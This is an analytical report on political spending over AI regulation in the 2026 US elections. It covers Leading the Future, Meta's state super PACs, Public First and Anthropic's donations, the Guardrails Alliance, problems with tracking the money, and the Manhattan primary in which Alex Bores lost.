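Innovation Council Action, a separate group backed by David Sacks, said it would score lawmakers on their support for President Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to help or oppose. A published scorecard makes deterrence more precise, because each lawmaker can see in advance which votes will count against her. It also gives her opponents a list of the votes she cast with the industry.

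### Meta's super PACs in the states

Meta set up its own super PACs instead of joining Leading the Future. On 26 August 2025, the day after Leading the Future's launch, it announced a California group called Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California (META California). It announced a national one, the American Technology Excellence Project, on 23 September. By February 2026 it had put $65 million into the two, according to AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026).

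Both work on state elections. Axios' *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation* (2025) explained that Congress seemed unlikely to pass much technology law soon, so busy state legislatures were the companies' biggest problem. Brian Rice, Meta's vice president of public policy, complained of "a growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations" in a statement quoted by Quartz. The national group backs candidates from both parties, and its operators are Brian Baker, a Republican operative, and Hilltop Public Solutions, a Democratic firm.

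State races are a cheaper way to influence AI law. One Meta-backed group spent more than $1.2 million on Texas's state primaries, including those for comptroller and the legislature, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Leading the Future spent more than that on Jackson's House race alone. Few voters can name their state legislators, who also write the bills that companies have the most trouble stopping.

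Meta's $65 million should not all be counted as spending against AI safety laws, because the company's aims are broader than frontier AI. It created the national group to fight bills on technology policy in general. Meta also owns data centres in Texas, where officials have argued over whether to regulate data centre construction because of the state's water shortage. The legislature will take up the issue in 2027. The state comptroller administers a tax exemption for data centres.

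The two strategies also complement each other, because Meta's state allies matter more if Congress remains deadlocked and Leading the Future doesn't get a federal law that overrides the states.

### Why the model fits AI less well

Fairshake could choose what its races were about because few voters cared about crypto. Brad Carson of Public First predicted to NOTUS in January 2026 that this would not work for AI, "a broad, general-purpose technology that everyone has a view on". He has mostly been right. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that in November voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

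In the invented example, each member would accept a one-point drop in her chance of re-election to vote for the safety bill. If voters would reward her for that vote, the fund has to threaten her with a larger loss to deter her. Anger at data centres is an imperfect guide to how voters would respond to the bill, because it is largely about electricity, water and land. A voter who opposes a new data centre may have no opinion on whether developers should report stolen model weights.

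Unpopularity can also make the network's support a burden. In April 2026, advocacy groups urged a group of Democrats to reject help from Leading the Future. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews nicknamed her opponent, Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline". Graham lost after receiving more of the network's support than any other candidate.

Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated shortly before the election that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told him that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". Caution about public opinion is a likely reason for the small share, but the Fairshake model favours safe seats anyway. Fairshake itself, however, spent heavily on close races in the same election.

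AI donors also faced an organised opponent, which Fairshake did not have in 2024. Public First spent about $15 million supporting Bores, nearly twice what Leading the Future spent against him. Bores still lost, but to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. A legislator considering a similar bill could conclude either that the industry will attack her or that someone will pay for her defence.

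Finally, the AI industry is divided over what it wants. Crypto's largest companies paid into one network and refilled it quickly. Coinbase gave Fairshake $23 million on 20 December 2024, six weeks after the election, and Ripple gave the same amount a month later. By contrast, Anthropic funds the other side of the AI dispute, and OpenAI's own staff objected to Brockman's giving. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal messages to describe their pressure on him. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that he told them the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction". Later in October, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

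Legislators will find a super PAC's threats credible in 2028 only if they expect it to have money then. Leading the Future ended the 2026 elections with just over $20 million. Fairshake has $67.4 million in cash remaining, according to Citation Needed.

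## Counter-spending by safety-aligned donors

Until late 2025, supporters of frontier-AI bills paid mostly for research, advocacy and lobbying. Coefficient Giving had granted roughly $9 million to the Center for AI Safety, whose advocacy arm later became one of SB 1047's three sponsors. These grants are the best-documented funding behind the sponsors. Charities cannot spend such money on elections, so donors who wanted to help a legislator keep their seat needed different organisations.

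### How Public First works

Brad Carson, a Democrat who had represented Oklahoma in Congress, and Chris Stewart, a Republican who had represented Utah, founded Public First Action in November 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). It is a 501(c)(4) nonprofit with three super PACs, which Citation Needed's *Public First* describes as a lead committee called Public First and one arm for each party. Carson leads Jobs and Democracy PAC, which supports Democrats, and Stewart leads Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans.

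Public First is structured like Leading the Future, but most of its election money passes through the nonprofit, which does not have to name its donors. Leading the Future's biggest known donors gave to its main super PAC, which must disclose them. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows that Jobs and Democracy had raised $20.7 million by 30 September 2026, including $15.4 million from Public First Action.

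The super PACs' balances made the network look poorer than it was. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that Public First's three super PACs held about $2.1 million at the end of June, compared with $31.5 million for Leading the Future, and concluded that safety groups were far behind in fundraising. But Carson had said in April that the nonprofit held more than $50 million, and it could pass much of that to the super PACs when they needed it.

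When Anthropic announced its first gift to Public First, it listed the network's four policy priorities: more openness from frontier developers about how they manage risks, a strong federal framework for AI, export controls on AI chips, and rules aimed at the nearest dangers, which the group takes to be biological weapons and cyberattacks.

The network applies these priorities loosely when choosing candidates. It spent about $808,000 supporting Kevin Hern's Senate campaign in Oklahoma, which Leading the Future also supported. Citation Needed's count, which misses some later spending, covers $23.3 million in 14 races. More than half of that supported Alex Bores. In the other races, the network spent about $6.5 million supporting Republicans and $2.4 million supporting Democrats.

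Leaning towards Republicans makes sense for a group that wants to stop preemption, because Republican leaders in Congress have pushed hardest for it. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, told CNBC that overriding state laws was "going to be the foundation of anything we do". A few Republican defectors were enough to defeat the moratorium in 2025. In July 2026, Public First Action also announced a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

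### Anthropic's two gifts

Anthropic has given Public First Action $20 million twice. It announced the first gift on 12 February 2026, saying that it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while "vast resources" flowed to groups opposing AI safeguards (Anthropic, 2026). It announced the second on 21 July and said its total was now $40 million (Anthropic, 2026). Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026) also reports that the July gift was in addition to February's.

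In July Anthropic said that Public First Action could not spend either gift on electing or defeating candidates at any level of government. The February announcement had not mentioned this restriction, and some early coverage gave the opposite impression, as in the Bloomberg Government headline *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). A spokesman had described the restriction to CNBC by 9 July, before the second gift.

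Anthropic's share of the network's funding also depends on the date. On 30 June Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that Anthropic had given nothing since February. That puts Anthropic's share at about a quarter, with some $60 million from others. Citation Needed's description of the network as "funded chiefly" by Anthropic doesn't fit those figures, unless Anthropic's staff or investors gave much of the rest anonymously.

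The restriction on Anthropic's money probably limits election spending less than it appears to. Public First Action would have had to pay for some public education anyway, so Anthropic's gifts free other donors' money for elections. The gifts also help the nonprofit stay under the usual 50% ceiling on election work, since it can spend a dollar on elections for each dollar it spends on education. Anthropic's $40 million could therefore allow up to $40 million of election spending funded by other donors.

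The filings contain no evidence that Public First Action has broken the terms. Its other donors had given several times the $15.4 million it passed to Jobs and Democracy. But outsiders cannot check whether it has complied, because the nonprofit does not publish which donor's money paid for what.

### Amodei, his staff and employees of rival companies

Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million to the lead super PAC on 4 May. His donation did not carry these terms, and the PAC can spend it for or against candidates.

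Public First's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) shows that five other Anthropic employees gave the committee a total of $2,154,900 between April and June. A software engineer at Google DeepMind gave $250,000 and an OpenAI employee gave $5,000. In all, Anthropic employees supplied 92% of the $3.4 million the committee raised in those three months, and it passed $3.3 million on to other committees.

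The filings partly confirm Carson's statement that employees of rival companies support the network, but the sums are small compared with Anthropic's. Transformer's tracker also lists $50,000 to Jobs and Democracy from someone at Meta's AI laboratory. Employees of rival companies may have given more to the nonprofit, whose donations outsiders cannot see. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) reported that political giving by OpenAI's workers had aligned with Anthropic's side of the dispute. Their giving is better evidence of conviction than Anthropic employees' gifts, because OpenAI's staff gain nothing when a competitor gets the policies it wants.

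Anthropic and its employees also spend money on politics in other ways. In April the company formed AnthroPAC, an ordinary PAC funded by employ
gifts of up to $5,000 a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns* (Beale, 2026) reported that employees gave to candidates and committees in Massachusetts while legislators there considered AI safety rules. The company's federal lobbying spending more than quadrupled in a year, to $1.56 million in the first quarter of 2026, compared with OpenAI's $1.02 million. Those figures come from the campaign-finance group Issue One, quoted in WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026).

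### The Guardrails Alliance

The Guardrails Alliance, launched on 18 June 2026, opposes Leading the Future for partly different reasons than Public First does. Its founders are Leah Hunt-Hendrix and Shaunna Thomas, who co-founded the gender justice group UltraViolet. Its funders include the American Federation of Teachers, the Working Families Party, the American Association of University Professors, and current and former technology workers. It campaigns for AI safety rules and against billionaires' influence on elections. It also campaigns for workers' rights, which are not among Public First's four priorities.

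The group is also much smaller. Constantin (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance*, reported that the group had about $5 million at its disposal and hoped to raise $15 million. Less than two weeks later, its super PAC held under $400,000. Some of the difference had probably been spent on advertising or only been pledged.

Because it has so little money, the group wants Leading the Future's support to hurt the candidates who receive it. Adam Green, a board member of its sister nonprofit, told Wimbish that the aim was "to turn their volume from an asset to a liability". He compared this to a Wisconsin court election in which he believes Elon Musk's $30 million in spending drove people to vote against Musk's side.

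In October the group put $1.2 million into advertising against three candidates backed by Leading the Future. *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) identifies them as Republicans Aaron Flint in Montana and Jay Feely in Arizona, and Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles. Gomez's opponent was a democratic socialist, so some of the group's progressive funders may have preferred her for reasons unrelated to AI.

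### Where the two networks agree and where they differ

Public First and Leading the Future both support protecting children online and say they want federal rules for AI. They disagree about what Congress must enact before it overrides state laws. Josh Vlasto of Leading the Future told CNBC he wanted a "broad, national, consistent framework". Public First opposes preemption unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards.

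In principle, a strict federal law that replaced state laws could satisfy both Public First and Leading the Future. Carson's response to the draft Great American AI Act suggests that such a deal would be difficult. He opposed the draft's preemption of state laws even though it included outside audits and incident reports. This seems inconsistent with his willingness to accept preemption, unless he thought the draft was far from comprehensive. In practice, Public First wants to see the federal duties before it accepts preemption, while Leading the Future backs candidates who promise a national framework whose duties nobody has yet specified.

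### Whether Anthropic is paying for rules that suit it

Critics suspect that Anthropic wants rules that would help its business. Molly White, the researcher behind Citation Needed, told NPR that the two networks' antagonism "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". In February Anthropic replied that effective regulation would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself, and that transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models.

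That reply works better for some policies than for others. Export controls on chips would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. In July the company also asked for action against "distillation attacks", in which a rival trains its model on another model's answers. Such action would directly protect Anthropic's products. These policies may still be right, but they place little burden on Anthropic. Transparency rules do burden it, though probably less than they burden some rivals.

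In the same July announcement, Anthropic called for penalties on companies that break safety rules and for a government power to slow or block dangerous models. The charge of self-interest is weakest for these proposals, because a company with some of the most capable models has a lot to lose from such a power, and Anthropic had recently been forced to withdraw Fable 5 under an improvised version of it. This doesn't establish the company's motives, which may well be mixed.

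### Undisclosed donors

The criticism about secrecy is harder to answer. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts both Anthropic and OpenAI among a small group of companies and investors whose money drowns out ordinary voters. It objects to election spending by groups that don't disclose their donors ("dark money"), whichever policy they favour, and Public First Action is such a group.

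Anthropic announced its own gifts, though the law did not require it to. But about three-quarters of the money Public First Action had raised by the end of June came from other donors, most of whom the public cannot identify. Leading the Future has also not disclosed all its donors, but its super PACs' filings account for roughly half of the more than $140 million it says the network has raised, so a larger share of its money can be traced to named donors. Public First asks AI developers to let the public see how they manage risks, and it could publish its own donors' names at any time.

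### Using the methods they condemn

Carson defends the spending as protection for legislators against a threat the other side created. "No elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards," he said in June. If the industry's money works by frightening legislators, promising to help its targets is a reasonable response, and a promise without money behind it would not reassure many of them.

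The record partly supports Carson. By Citation Needed's count, only 4% of Public First's spending went to attacks, compared with 22% of Leading the Future's. Most of Public First's attacks were on Daniel Franzese, a Republican running in the same Florida district as a candidate the network supported, and it spent nothing against Democrats. But Public First also ran advertisements about immigration raids that left out who paid for them and why, and Carson's argument doesn't justify those.

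*Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reported that Guardrails Action, the Guardrails Alliance's nonprofit, had warned politicians of "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety rules. Fairshake and Leading the Future have used the same kind of threat. The main difference is that Guardrails tells voters it is attacking a candidate because of AI money, so they can judge the complaint for themselves.

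### A target on their own allies

Support from an AI company can also hurt the candidate it is meant to help. Once Anthropic's allies were spending millions to support Bores, Think Big could tell Manhattan Democrats that corporate interests had "bought and sold" him. The industry did not mount comparable attacks on Micah Lasher, who co-sponsored the RAISE Act and ran against Bores.

The safety donors did not cause the first attack, because Leading the Future was already advertising against Bores in December 2025, two months before Anthropic's first gift. Lasher may have avoided attack because he was not the bill's lead author, so comparing him with Bores is weak evidence of how safety money affects a candidate. The donors' later spending may still have led Leading the Future to spend more against Bores than it had planned. A legislator offered this kind of help has to weigh the extra advertising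 against the attacks it might provoke, and she may not get to choose, because a super PAC can support her without her permission.

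## How the spending is measured and what the totals show

Published totals for AI money in the 2026 elections range from $43 million to $237 million. The totals differ mostly because they cover different groups and dates, and because some measure money raised while others measure money spent.

### The records and the trackers

| Record | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| FEC filings | Gifts to super PACs, and spending for or against federal candidates | Most nonprofit donors, state races and most issue advertising |
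| Federal lobbying reports | What a company spends on lobbying Washington each quarter | How much of that concerned AI safety |
| California and New York lobbying records | Spending on lobbying state officials | How much went on each bill |
| Nonprofit tax returns | A group's yearly income, spending and grants | Donors' names, and anything recent |
| Meta's Ad Library | Who paid for advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and roughly how much | Television, text messages and other websites |

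FEC figures for spending on candidates are nearly current, but figures for donations, transfers and bank balances can be months old. On 2 December 2026, Transformer's tracker still showed Public First's finances as of 30 September, and the post-election reports were due the next day.

Journalists often rely on trackers that sort FEC data. Transformer's tracker collects new filings every six hours, replaces amended reports and matches donors to AI companies by employer, according to its *About This Tracker* page. Molly White's tracker, Tech Influence Watch, groups committees into networks, which Citation Needed's *Networks* defines as clusters that share operatives, donors and goals, and move money among themselves.

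Other counts are broader. The Public Citizen analysis that Sledge cites covers crypto and sports betting as well as AI. The $237 million figure, from Tech Oversight Project's *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs*, is the amount 17 groups had raised by 12 June. They had spent about $54 million.

These trackers can list individuals' donations under a company's name. Citation Needed lists $3,154,900 from "Anthropic PBC" to Public First's super PACs, but the money came from Dario Amodei and five employees.

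### From a promise to the money left over

Leading the Future's finances show why the stage of the money matters.

| Stage | Leading the Future |
|---|---|
| Announced, including affiliates | More than $140 million by April 2026 |
| Raised by its super PACs from outside donors | About $76 million |
| Transferred to Think Big and American Mission | $40 million |
| Spent for or against federal candidates | $37.6 million |
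| Left after the election | Just over $20 million |

The announced totals probably included money that had been promised but not yet received. At the end of 2025, the network claimed to have raised $125 million and to have $70 million in cash. NOTUS found just under $50 million of that cash in the filings of the network's three super PACs.

If the network had received $125 million and still had $70 million, it would have spent $55 million. But by the end of January its super PACs had entered only two congressional races, and Build American AI's largest known campaign cost $10 million. Koltai attributes the $125 million to FEC filings, but the gifts listed in them add up to much less.

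Citation Needed puts the total raised at $80.8 million, about $5 million more than the network's listed donors gave. The extra money appears under Think Big, whose only large outside donor, Ron Conway, gave $500,000. The main super PAC had sent Think Big transfers of $5 million, so the tracker probably counted one of them as a new gift.

Spending on candidates and unspent cash account for about $58 million of the $76 million raised. Another $3 million went to a committee for Florida's state elections. The other $15 million or so probably went to staff, consultants, research and other costs that do not count as independent expenditures.

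### How a dollar gets counted twice

A gift to Public First Action can pass through the lead super PAC to one of the party arms before it pays for an advertisement, and each recipient counts it as money raised.

By the autumn, the lead super PAC had raised $4.9 million and Jobs and Democracy $20.7 million. Defending Our Values had received at least $8.2 million. These add up to $33.8 million, but Koltai found that $4.3 million of that was transfers from the lead super PAC to the other two. The three had therefore taken in about $29.5 million from outside sources.

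The nonprofit Public First Action had supplied $24.3 million of the super PACs' $33.8 million. It said it had raised $80 million by June, and adding that to the super PACs' total would give almost $114 million. If the nonprofit alone raised the $80 million, only about $85 million had entered the network.

The word "spent" can also mislead, because it can include transfers as well as campaign spending. Transformer's tracker shows that the lead super PAC had spent $4.43 million by 30 September but had made no independent expenditures. Nearly all of that money was transfers, and the PAC's affiliates reported the campaign spending.

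### Three totals for one Manhattan primary

The Democratic primary in New York's 12th District is a good test of the spending totals because both networks spent heavily on Alex Bores. Sledge put their spending at $21.3 million, and Stan gave two figures that add up to about $23 million. Rogelberg (2026) gave a higher total in the *Fortune* article *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*.

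| Source | Against Bores | For Bores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation Needed | $8.2 million | $13.2 million | $21.4 million |
| Sledge | Not separated | Not separated | $21.3 million |
| Stan | More than $8.1 million | About $15 million | About $23 million |
| Rogelberg | $8 million | $19 million | $27 million |

The dates of these counts explain little of the difference between them. All of them appeared after New Yorkers voted on 23 June. Citation Needed also recorded the same $15.6 million of Public First support for Democrats in July and October, so late filings did not change that side's total much.

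The main difference is which groups each source counted as supporting Bores. Citation Needed's figures cover only Think Big, which opposed him, and Jobs and Democracy, which supported him. Those figures add up to the same total as Sledge's, apart from rounding.

Rogelberg counted all "pro-safety" super PACs. Transformer's tracker also gives that label to two groups outside the Public First network, You Can Push Back and Dream NYC. Its count from before the primary showed $1.9 million from You Can Push Back and about $582,000 from Dream NYC. Citation Needed lists another $85,000 from You Can Push Back in the last week, and $285,000 from the Guardrails Alliance.

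Adding Jobs and Democracy's $13.2 million brings the total to about $16.1 million, $2.9 million less than Rogelberg's $19 million. Late spending by the smaller groups could account for the difference. Jobs and Democracy had spent only $3 million when Transformer made its early count, so more than three-quarters of its spending came afterwards.

Stan attributes the whole $15 million to Public First, which is $1.8 million more than Citation Needed found. That difference is close to You Can Push Back's $1.9 million, so Stan's figure may include that group, but this is only a guess.

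The best figure for the contest between the two networks is $21.3 million, while $27 million is a reasonable estimate for all AI-focused super PACs. Neither figure includes direct gifts to Bores's campaign, which were small by comparison. Before the primary, Transformer had found about $357,000 in such gifts from employees of five AI companies, just over half of it from Anthropic's staff.

### The totals for the whole cycle

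Two days after the election, Stan reported that AI super PACs had spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to White's tracker. White's figure of $250 million for crypto and AI spending combined supports this, since subtracting the $170 million that Grigera Naón reported for crypto leaves $80 million.

The two main networks account for about $61 million. The Public First figures below stop at 22 October and leave about $400,000 unassigned to either party.

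| Spending | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| For Democrats | $10.6 million | $15.6 million |
| For Republicans | $18.8 million | $6.5 million |
| Against Democrats | $8.2 million | None |
| Against Republicans | None | $0.8 million |
| Total | $37.6 million | $23.3 million |

Groups outside the two networks account for most of the remaining $18 million. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, counted $21 million from "AI-skeptic" groups by late October, nearly half of it spent attacking candidates. That count must exclude the money for Bores, because it includes only $11 million in support for candidates, and Jobs and Democracy alone spent more than that on Bores.

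Including the $16 million to $19 million spent for Bores, the safety and sceptical groups spent between $37 million and $40 million. With Leading the Future's $37.6 million, the total is $75 million to $78 million, close to White's $79 million. The two sides seem to have spent about the same on federal candidates. This estimate combines trackers that may not cover exactly the same groups, and some of the sceptical groups care more about data centres than frontier-AI bills.

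In the summer, the apparent leader already depended on which groups were counted. Transformer's figures, which Rogelberg used in June, put the safety side ahead by nearly $28 million to $22 million. White's tracker, which compared only the two networks in July, put Leading the Future ahead by $24.7 million to $20.8 million. WYSU (2026) reported that OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks political money, had counted $43.3 million from AI super PACs in congressional races by mid-July.

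### Adding nonprofits, state committees and lobbying

Leading the Future's super PACs raised about two and a half times as much as Public First's. The gap is smaller when the nonprofits are included. Leading the Future claims $140 million, and Public First's total is $100 million if Anthropic's July gift is added to the $80 million that Public First Action claimed in June. Nobody outside the groups can check either claim, and the two sets of figures come from different months.

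Campaign Legal Center estimates that AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits. This figure includes donors on both sides of the debate over regulation, so only part of it went to opposing regulation.

Most of these totals also leave out state races, which matter for Meta. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* lists $65 million in two Meta committees that it calls dormant, but only $1.9 million of spending by Meta's groups. Leading the Future had spent $26.3 million at the time. Meta looked like one of the largest participants by money raised, although it had spent little of that money on campaigns so far.

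The AI developers spend much less on their own lobbying than their allies spend on elections. At their first-quarter pace, Anthropic and OpenAI would together spend about $10 million on federal lobbying in 2026, roughly a sixth of what the two networks spent on candidates. The full-year totals won't be known until January 2027, when companies report their October to December spending.

Fairshake, a crypto industry super PAC, spent $154.5 million on the 2026 elections, about twice as much as all the AI super PACs together and four times as much as Leading the Future.

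### The payments through Delaware

Leading the Future's party arms pay most of their bills through two little-known companies in Delaware. By late October Think Big had paid $21.3 million to Lantern Production Consultants, and American Mission had paid $17.4 million to Summit Ridge Media Group. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) gives these sums in a summary of Sledge's investigation. (Think Big's payments happen to equal the two networks' spending on the Bores race, but they cover its work in every race.)

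The $38.7 million is mostly the same money that the super PACs reported spending on candidates, so adding it to their totals would count most of it twice. The arrangement hides which consultants, producers and pollsters did the work and how much each received, but not which candidates the advertisements supported or attacked.

Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for stricter election rules, complained to the FEC on 5 May. Its *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* says that Lantern had received 96.8% of Think Big's spending and Summit Ridge had received 94.4% of American Mission's. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) adds that the companies registered on the same day and gave mail centres as their addresses.

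The central question in the legal dispute is whether these companies are real businesses. A super PAC can hire a genuine agency that subcontracts some of its work, but Campaign Legal Center argues that a super PAC must name the subcontractors if it uses a shell company to conceal them. It also argues in *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* that neither company appears to operate at arm's length from the super PAC that pays it.

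The wide range of services and shared registration date make the complaint plausible, but they do not prove that the companies do no work of their own. Campaign Legal Center suggests contractors may have wanted to avoid public criticism, or pressure from politicians to work for only one party. According to Bot Mutiny, Leading the Future told *Wired* its tactics were legal. The FEC has too few commissioners to rule on the complaint.

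### Money that outsiders cannot trace

The larger gap is in information about donors. Public First Action provided roughly four-fifths of the $29.5 million that Public First's super PACs raised, so outsiders cannot trace most of that money to a person or company. Build American AI's income is just as hard to trace.

Public records also cannot show how much either side spent on issue advertising, because no single record covers all of it.

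The nonprofits' tax returns for 2026 will eventually show their total income and spending, though perhaps not until late 2027.

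## What the spending did in the 2026 elections

Sledge found that the two main AI networks, Leading the Future and Public First, spent roughly $61 million on federal candidates over the year, $50.7 million of it in the primaries. They spent about a third of the total on a single race, Alex Bores's run for a House seat in Manhattan.

### The Democratic primary in New York's 12th District

The Manhattan district includes Midtown and the Upper East and Upper West Sides, and Democrats there outnumber Republicans by more than six to one, according to *Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic primary for Manhattan U.S. House seat* (Campbell and Wuthmann, 2026). Its congressman, Jerry Nadler, was retiring after more than three decades, so the primary would in effect choose his successor.

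Leading the Future named Bores as its first target on 17 November 2025. Its leaders accused him of pushing "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" the country's lead in AI, according to Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat in opening shot* (2025). They meant the RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul had not yet signed. Bores was also promising to regulate AI in Congress. He was an easier target than a sitting member because he had never held federal office and faced a crowded field.

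Bores wrote in The Nation (2026) that the group first pledged to spend "millions" against him and three weeks later raised the pledge to at least $10 million. By his account, its founders had said publicly that they wanted to "make an example" of him.

Bores used the attack in his own campaign from the first day. Common Dreams quotes his reply that people who feared regulation by someone who understood their business were "telling on themselves", and Particle.news' *AI-Backed Super PAC Targets N.Y. Lawmaker Behind RAISE Act in First Move* reports that he turned the announcement into a fundraising appeal. The Tech Oversight Project (2025) said in a press release the same day that the attack strengthened his reputation on AI safety. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Consider supporting Alex Bores* said that the industry was trying "to crush him, utterly".

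Most of the money that answered the attack came through other super PACs. City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026) puts the spending against Bores at roughly $8 million and the spending for him at around $18 million, including money from a super PAC funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen. (Other totals differ mainly in which groups they include.)

Bores had an advantage of more than two to one in AI money alone. But Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, put $10 million into a super PAC supporting Micah Lasher, a state assemblyman who had once worked for him. If Bloomberg's money counts as spending against Bores, Lasher's main rival, outside groups spent about $18 million on each side.

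Lasher won on 23 June with 39% of the vote to Bores's 35%. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, took 11%, Nina Schwalbe, who gained support late in the race, took 7%, and George Conway, a critic of Trump, took 6%. In his victory speech, Lasher said he would not take his cues from either of "the two big AI companies". He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres, and Rogelberg reports that Lasher promised to pursue the same AI rules as Bores.

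### Why Bores lost

Some reporters treated the result as a victory for the industry. City & State named OpenAI among the night's winners, and NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* called it one of Leading the Future's first successes in a competitive race. The margin was only four points, so the attacks may well have mattered. They decided the race if they moved slightly more than 2% of voters from Bores to Lasher.

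Even so, the warning to other legislators was confusing. Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress told Rogelberg the intended message was that anyone who pushes AI rules without the industry's input will become a target. But Lasher had put his name to the same bill, and he won. A cautious legislator might conclude that she can vote for such a bill as long as someone else leads it.

Bores's allies think the attack helped him. Nathan Calvin of Encode said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash took him "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". Bores later said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny.

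Calvin has an interest in this account, since his group campaigns for laws like the RAISE Act. Little-known candidates in crowded races also often start in single digits and rise once they begin to advertise. The attack probably did attract money. Public First had promised to defend legislators the industry targeted, and few first-time candidates for Congress get $18 million of outside help. Even without the attack, Public First might have backed the candidate who wrote the RAISE Act, though perhaps not on that scale.

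Another explanation for Lasher's win has little to do with AI. Nadler and Hochul endorsed Lasher, who had worked for Nadler and presented himself as the most experienced candidate, according to Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026). Rogelberg describes him as the expected winner. She also cites a survey of more than 6,000 people by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, in which AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but ranked 29th of 39.

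The simplest explanation is that the favourite won with the retiring congressman's support and a billionaire's money, in a race where the AI networks' spending may have cancelled out. The attacks may have had some effect, but the result would look much the same if they had none.

Neither network got what it wanted. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million, but the Democratic nomination went to a co-sponsor of the bill it was campaigning against. Kovacevich said that Public First had hoped to boast of electing a champion of AI regulation but could not.

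### Primaries in Texas, North Carolina, Illinois and Utah

AI groups spent about $2.8 million on seven candidates for Congress in the Texas primaries, according to The Texas Tribune. Chris Gober, for whom American Mission had bought nearly half of the advertising, won the Republican nomination for an open seat. Buying that much of the advertising could matter most in a primary with no incumbent, but Gober, a Trump conservative with ties to Elon Musk, may have won without it.

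Public First's network spent its $1.6 million on Valerie Foushee in the last week of her North Carolina primary against Nida Allam, a county commissioner running to her left. An opinion article in The Nation (2026) noted that Allam was promising to take on the AI lobby, and that Foushee sat on a commission House Democrats had set up to draft AI rules. Foushee was still in the running in October, when Rouhandeh listed her as one of only two candidates with more than $1 million in support from AI-sceptical groups.

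*The Nation* made the same complaint about Illinois, where it said AI companies' money was working against Junaid Ahmed, another Democrat who had promised to confront the industry. Leading the Future's largest sums there supported two former members of Congress, Jesse Jackson Jr. and Melissa Bean. The two networks fought over Bores, so the article goes too far in treating them as interchangeable, but it is right that both often preferred established politicians to critics of the industry. For Public First, a member of the commission that would draft the party's AI rules was arguably more useful than a newcomer with stronger views.

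Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, made criticism of AI super PAC money a theme of his campaign for the state Senate. The White House had pressed him to drop a bill on AI transparency, but he refused to give up the issue. He won his primary on the same day that Bores lost. His win is evidence that a Republican could defy the Trump administration on AI and survive a primary, but it is only one race, and for a state office.

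Another Utah race that day went the other way. Representative Blake Moore defeated Karianne Lisonbee, a state legislator who had tried to make his position on a huge proposed data centre a central issue. Moore had not opposed the project outright, arguing that data centres mattered for national security and that local communities should have a say over water.

### The move to safe seats

Both networks spent far less after the primaries. Shortly before the November election, Sledge compared the AI super PACs' direct spending with independent race ratings and found that only 5% had gone to contested general-election races. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election, although its latest filings showed $34 million in cash. It ended up spending about $10 million, mostly in safe seats, according to a WIRED report cited by Stan.

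The 5% figure depends on which races count as contested. Five per cent of the networks' spending at that point was roughly $3 million, less than the about $4.5 million that Leading the Future's allies had already put into the South Carolina Senate race alone. Either the ratings still treated that seat as safe or some of the money had gone into the primary. Polls showed the race tied by the end of October.

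Public hostility to AI probably explains part of the drop. *AI Has Become a Punching Bag* (Dayen, 2026) reported a month before the election that even the industry's richest donors were holding back because their money might hurt candidates more than it helped. If so, spending would have been riskiest in close races, which a few offended voters could decide.

A fund that favours safe seats spends mostly in the primaries. By October, more spending would gain it little except the gratitude of candidates who are about to win.

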